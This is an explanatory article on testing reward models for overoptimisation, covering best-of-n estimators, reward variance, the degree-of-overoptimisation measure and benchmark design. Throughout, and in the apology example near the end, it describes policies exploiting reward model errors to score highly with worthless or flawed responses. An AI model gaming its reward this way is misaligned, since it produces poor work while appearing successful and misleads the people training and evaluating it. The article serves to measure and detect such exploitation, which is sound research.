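If a reward model's errors are independent of quality, best-of-n sampling can't push the average gold reward below its starting level, however heavy the errors' tails, because among responses with the same error, it still favours the better ones. Heavy-tailed errors can make gold reward rise and then fall back towards that level. A tester who sees gold reward fall below its starting level can therefore conclude that the reward model favours some responses that are worse than average.

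### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also give poor results without being exploited. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write. The paper measures how much the scores differ using reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

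If a policy usually writes three answers, a reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order has perfect accuracy on them. It also gives the policy very little reason to prefer the best one. Razin and colleagues' lower limit on the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this minimum time by ten. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to some good response. That proof treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for each response, and assumes exact gradients.

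The experiments used real language models, with ArmoRM as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made another by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows some of these models, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
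|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one trained reward model even did better than ArmoRM, which defined the gold reward. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and sometimes fell.

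Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation depends on the squeezed model, which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models identically, so those five can't show which of the two matters.

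Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give a weak policy's answers widely different scores and a stronger policy's answers almost identical ones. Razin and colleagues proved that which of two reward models is better can therefore depend on the starting policy, and found the same in training runs with four public reward models. The least accurate of the four, with a RewardBench score of 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not the largest rise in gold reward.

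Slow learning and exploitation need different remedies. A policy that learns slowly may only need more training or a reward model that separates its responses better, but more training makes exploitation worse. Low reward variance slows learning only in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

### Running a trial optimisation

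The direct way to find out whether a reward model withstands optimisation is to optimise against it and have an independent judge score the results. Best-of-n is the easier version because it needs no training:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that played no part in training the reward model, and draw N responses to each from the starting policy.
2. Score every response with the reward model and with the judge.
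3. For each n up to N, calculate the average proxy and gold scores of the response that best-of-n would select.
4. Plot both scores against n, and note where gold reward stops rising and how far it then falls.

Drawing fresh samples for every n would waste most of the work. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses an estimator that gets every value from the same N responses. Sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let gold(i) be the gold score of the response in position i. Then

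gold reward at n = sum over i from n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold(i),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each weight is the chance that response i is the highest-scoring member of a random group of n. With N = 4 and n = 2, the weights on the second, third and fourth responses are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the four gold scores in order are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5, the gold reward is 0.23 at n = 1, 0.12 at n = 2 and −0.5 at n = 4.

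The next table applies the procedure to the reward model from the opening example. Gold scores for ordinary responses are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each response's proxy score is equal to its gold score. Worthless responses have a gold score of −3 and a proxy score of 5. The table's values are calculated averages, without sampling noise.

| n | Worthless winners | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gold reward if the judge chose | Share of possible gain |
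|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 98% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 96% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.51 | 2.01 | 2.34 | 86% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 3.32 | 1.51 | 2.83 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.35 | −0.71 | 3.24 | −22% |

Gold reward peaks at around n = 64, so overoptimisation starts there, and by n = 1,000 the selected responses are worse than random ones. Reading the selected responses can reveal the problem earlier, at n = 16. With 100 prompts, the sampling error of the average gold reward at n = 16 is about 0.08, as large as the loss we would be trying to detect. Reading the same 100 selected responses would turn up at least one worthless response about 80% of the time.

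For reinforcement learning, the tester saves regular checkpoints during a training run, samples responses to held-out prompts at each one, and averages their proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues first shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, which makes the curves easier to compare. They also found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward rather than against KL divergence.

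KL divergences are also hard to compare across papers because researchers calculate them differently. Averaging the log ratio of new to old probabilities, as the definition suggests, gives a noisy estimate that can be negative. *Reward Model Ensembles* instead averages half the square of the log ratio. The two estimates agree only when the policy has changed very little. If the log ratio is 10 for every response, the first estimate is 10 and the second is 50. Wen and colleagues use base-2 logarithms for best-of-n, so their values don't match those in nats either.

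The judge usually limits the size of the test. *Reward Model Ensembles* used about 700 GPU-hours to draw 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with two reward models. Wen and colleagues drew and scored almost 35 million responses for their comparison. A human judge can't score every candidate but only needs to score the winners, which takes 1,000 judgements for five values of n on 200 prompts.

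### Two ways to summarise the curves

The last column of the table shows the share of possible gain, a measure Wen and colleagues used in their experiment with flipped labels. They call it the normalised drop ratio, although higher is better. A negative value means optimisation did harm. Each value applies to only one amount of optimisation, and in the example the ratio ranges from 98% to −22% for the same reward model.

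Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, cover the whole curve with a measure they call the degree of overoptimisation, γ. They fit the best-of-n formula from the 2022 experiment, R(x) = x(α − βx), to the measured rewards, with x as the square root of the KL divergence. If f is the curve when the gold judge selects the responses and g is the curve when the proxy selects them, then

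γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to the largest x tested. The paper doesn't spell out that g measures gold reward, but its published values fit this reading. A perfect proxy has γ = 0, and one that selects at random has γ = 1.

The name is somewhat misleading, because a reward model can have a high γ without any overoptimisation. Suppose the judge's curve is f(x) = x(2 − 0.25x) and the test runs to x = 2. A proxy with g(x) = x(1.5 − 0.5x) has γ = 0.5 and is beginning to fail under optimisation, since its gold reward peaks at x = 1.5 and then falls. A proxy with g(x) = x(1 − 0.125x) also has γ = 0.5, but it is just a weak selector whose gold reward is still rising at x = 2. A tester should therefore report the position of the peak and the size of the fall alongside γ.

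### What makes a benchmark track the trial

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems. Each needed more than 500,000 scored responses, so the researchers looked for a cheaper benchmark that would give the same ranking. They built 16 versions from the same problems, varying who wrote the correct and incorrect solutions and how many of each the reward model had to compare. The table shows r² between benchmark score and γ for one of their two policies, with correctness as the gold reward. (An r² of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 in size.)

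| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.18 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a random model | One pair | 0.82 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 |
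| Three by random models | Three by random models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 |
| Three by random models | Three by random models | Every correct one must beat every incorrect one | 0.94 |

RewardBench's mathematics pairs use the format in the first row. ArmoRM scored 98.7% on them, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model, scored 66.4%. But in best-of-64 sampling on the same problems, ArmoRM's choices were correct 37.8% of the time and the Qwen model's 52.8%. The human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for GPT-4o's rewritten versions, so a reward model can often tell the two solutions in a pair apart without checking the mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions cut one small model's accuracy from 95.1% to 20.2%.

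The fourth row follows RM-Bench. Changing the style of one solution adds much less variety than collecting solutions from several models, so the benchmark tracks γ less well. RM-Bench can still be a good test of style bias, which is its intended purpose.

Kim and colleagues report that γ predicts best-of-64 results very well, but some of this agreement is automatic, because on the original 500 problems those results are one point on the curve that γ summarises. The PPO runs are a more independent check. There r² exceeded 0.7, although final accuracies ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% for the ten policies trained from the mathematics model. For the Llama policy, the version of γ based on a gold reward model is almost exactly 0.567 times the version based on correctness for 12 of the 13 other reward models, so the two versions are not separate confirmations.

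Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible, because the designs that tracked γ best were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ reached 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83. With ten or fewer reward models per policy, that difference could be chance, but the warning still makes sense because γ comes from best-of-n, and a benchmark tuned to one form of optimisation may suit another less well. The researchers also tried the nine-pair format on code and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16. In both domains, it ranked reward models better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did, although the relationship was much noisier on safety.

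### Choices that can mislead the tester

A trial run can give a false result in either direction.

| Choice | How it can hide exploitation | How it can exaggerate exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A strong penalty keeps the policy away from the errors | Without a penalty, the policy may reach text that the planned training never would |
| Run length, or largest n | The test ends before gold reward peaks | The test goes far beyond the planned stopping point |
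| Judge | It overrates the same responses as the reward model | It marks down harmless changes, such as shorter answers |
| Seeds | A single run happens to miss the exploit | A single run collapses for an unrelated reason |

The KL penalty in the trial should match the one planned for real training. In the 2022 experiment the penalty acted much like stopping early, so a second run without one helps show how much the result depends on it. Penalties can also change how reward models compare. When Wen and colleagues raised the penalty from 0 to 0.05, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.48 to 0.67, but the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy. The rise in correlation may be partly noise, because their main experiment, also without a penalty, gave 0.61. A penalty of 0.5 could make training collapse.

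Equal numbers of training steps don't guarantee equal optimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles*, policies learned more slowly from reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, so the researchers extended those runs from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. A reward model with low variance can look robust after 3,000 steps because the policy has barely begun to optimise against it. Comparing gold rewards at the same rise in proxy reward, on a common scale, helps avoid this mistake. If the proxy and gold reward curves are both nearly flat, the trial has not tested exploitation.

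The judge is the hardest choice to check from the curves, because an error it shares with the reward model makes both curves rise. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A judge that also favors polite answers might give the resulting policy high scores, but a person reading 50 of its responses would quickly notice the apologies. They also found that the policy's internal states looked clearly different for exploiting and normal responses. They showed this for only eight responses of each kind, so it is more useful for choosing which responses a person should read than for replacing that person.

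Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, and researchers often use three seeds or only one. If an exploit appears in one run out of five, three runs will all miss it 51% of the time, and it takes 11 runs to bring that below 10%. Best-of-n requires no training run, so a tester with limited compute can use more prompts and a larger n, then use the remaining compute for one or two reinforcement-learning runs with the planned settings.
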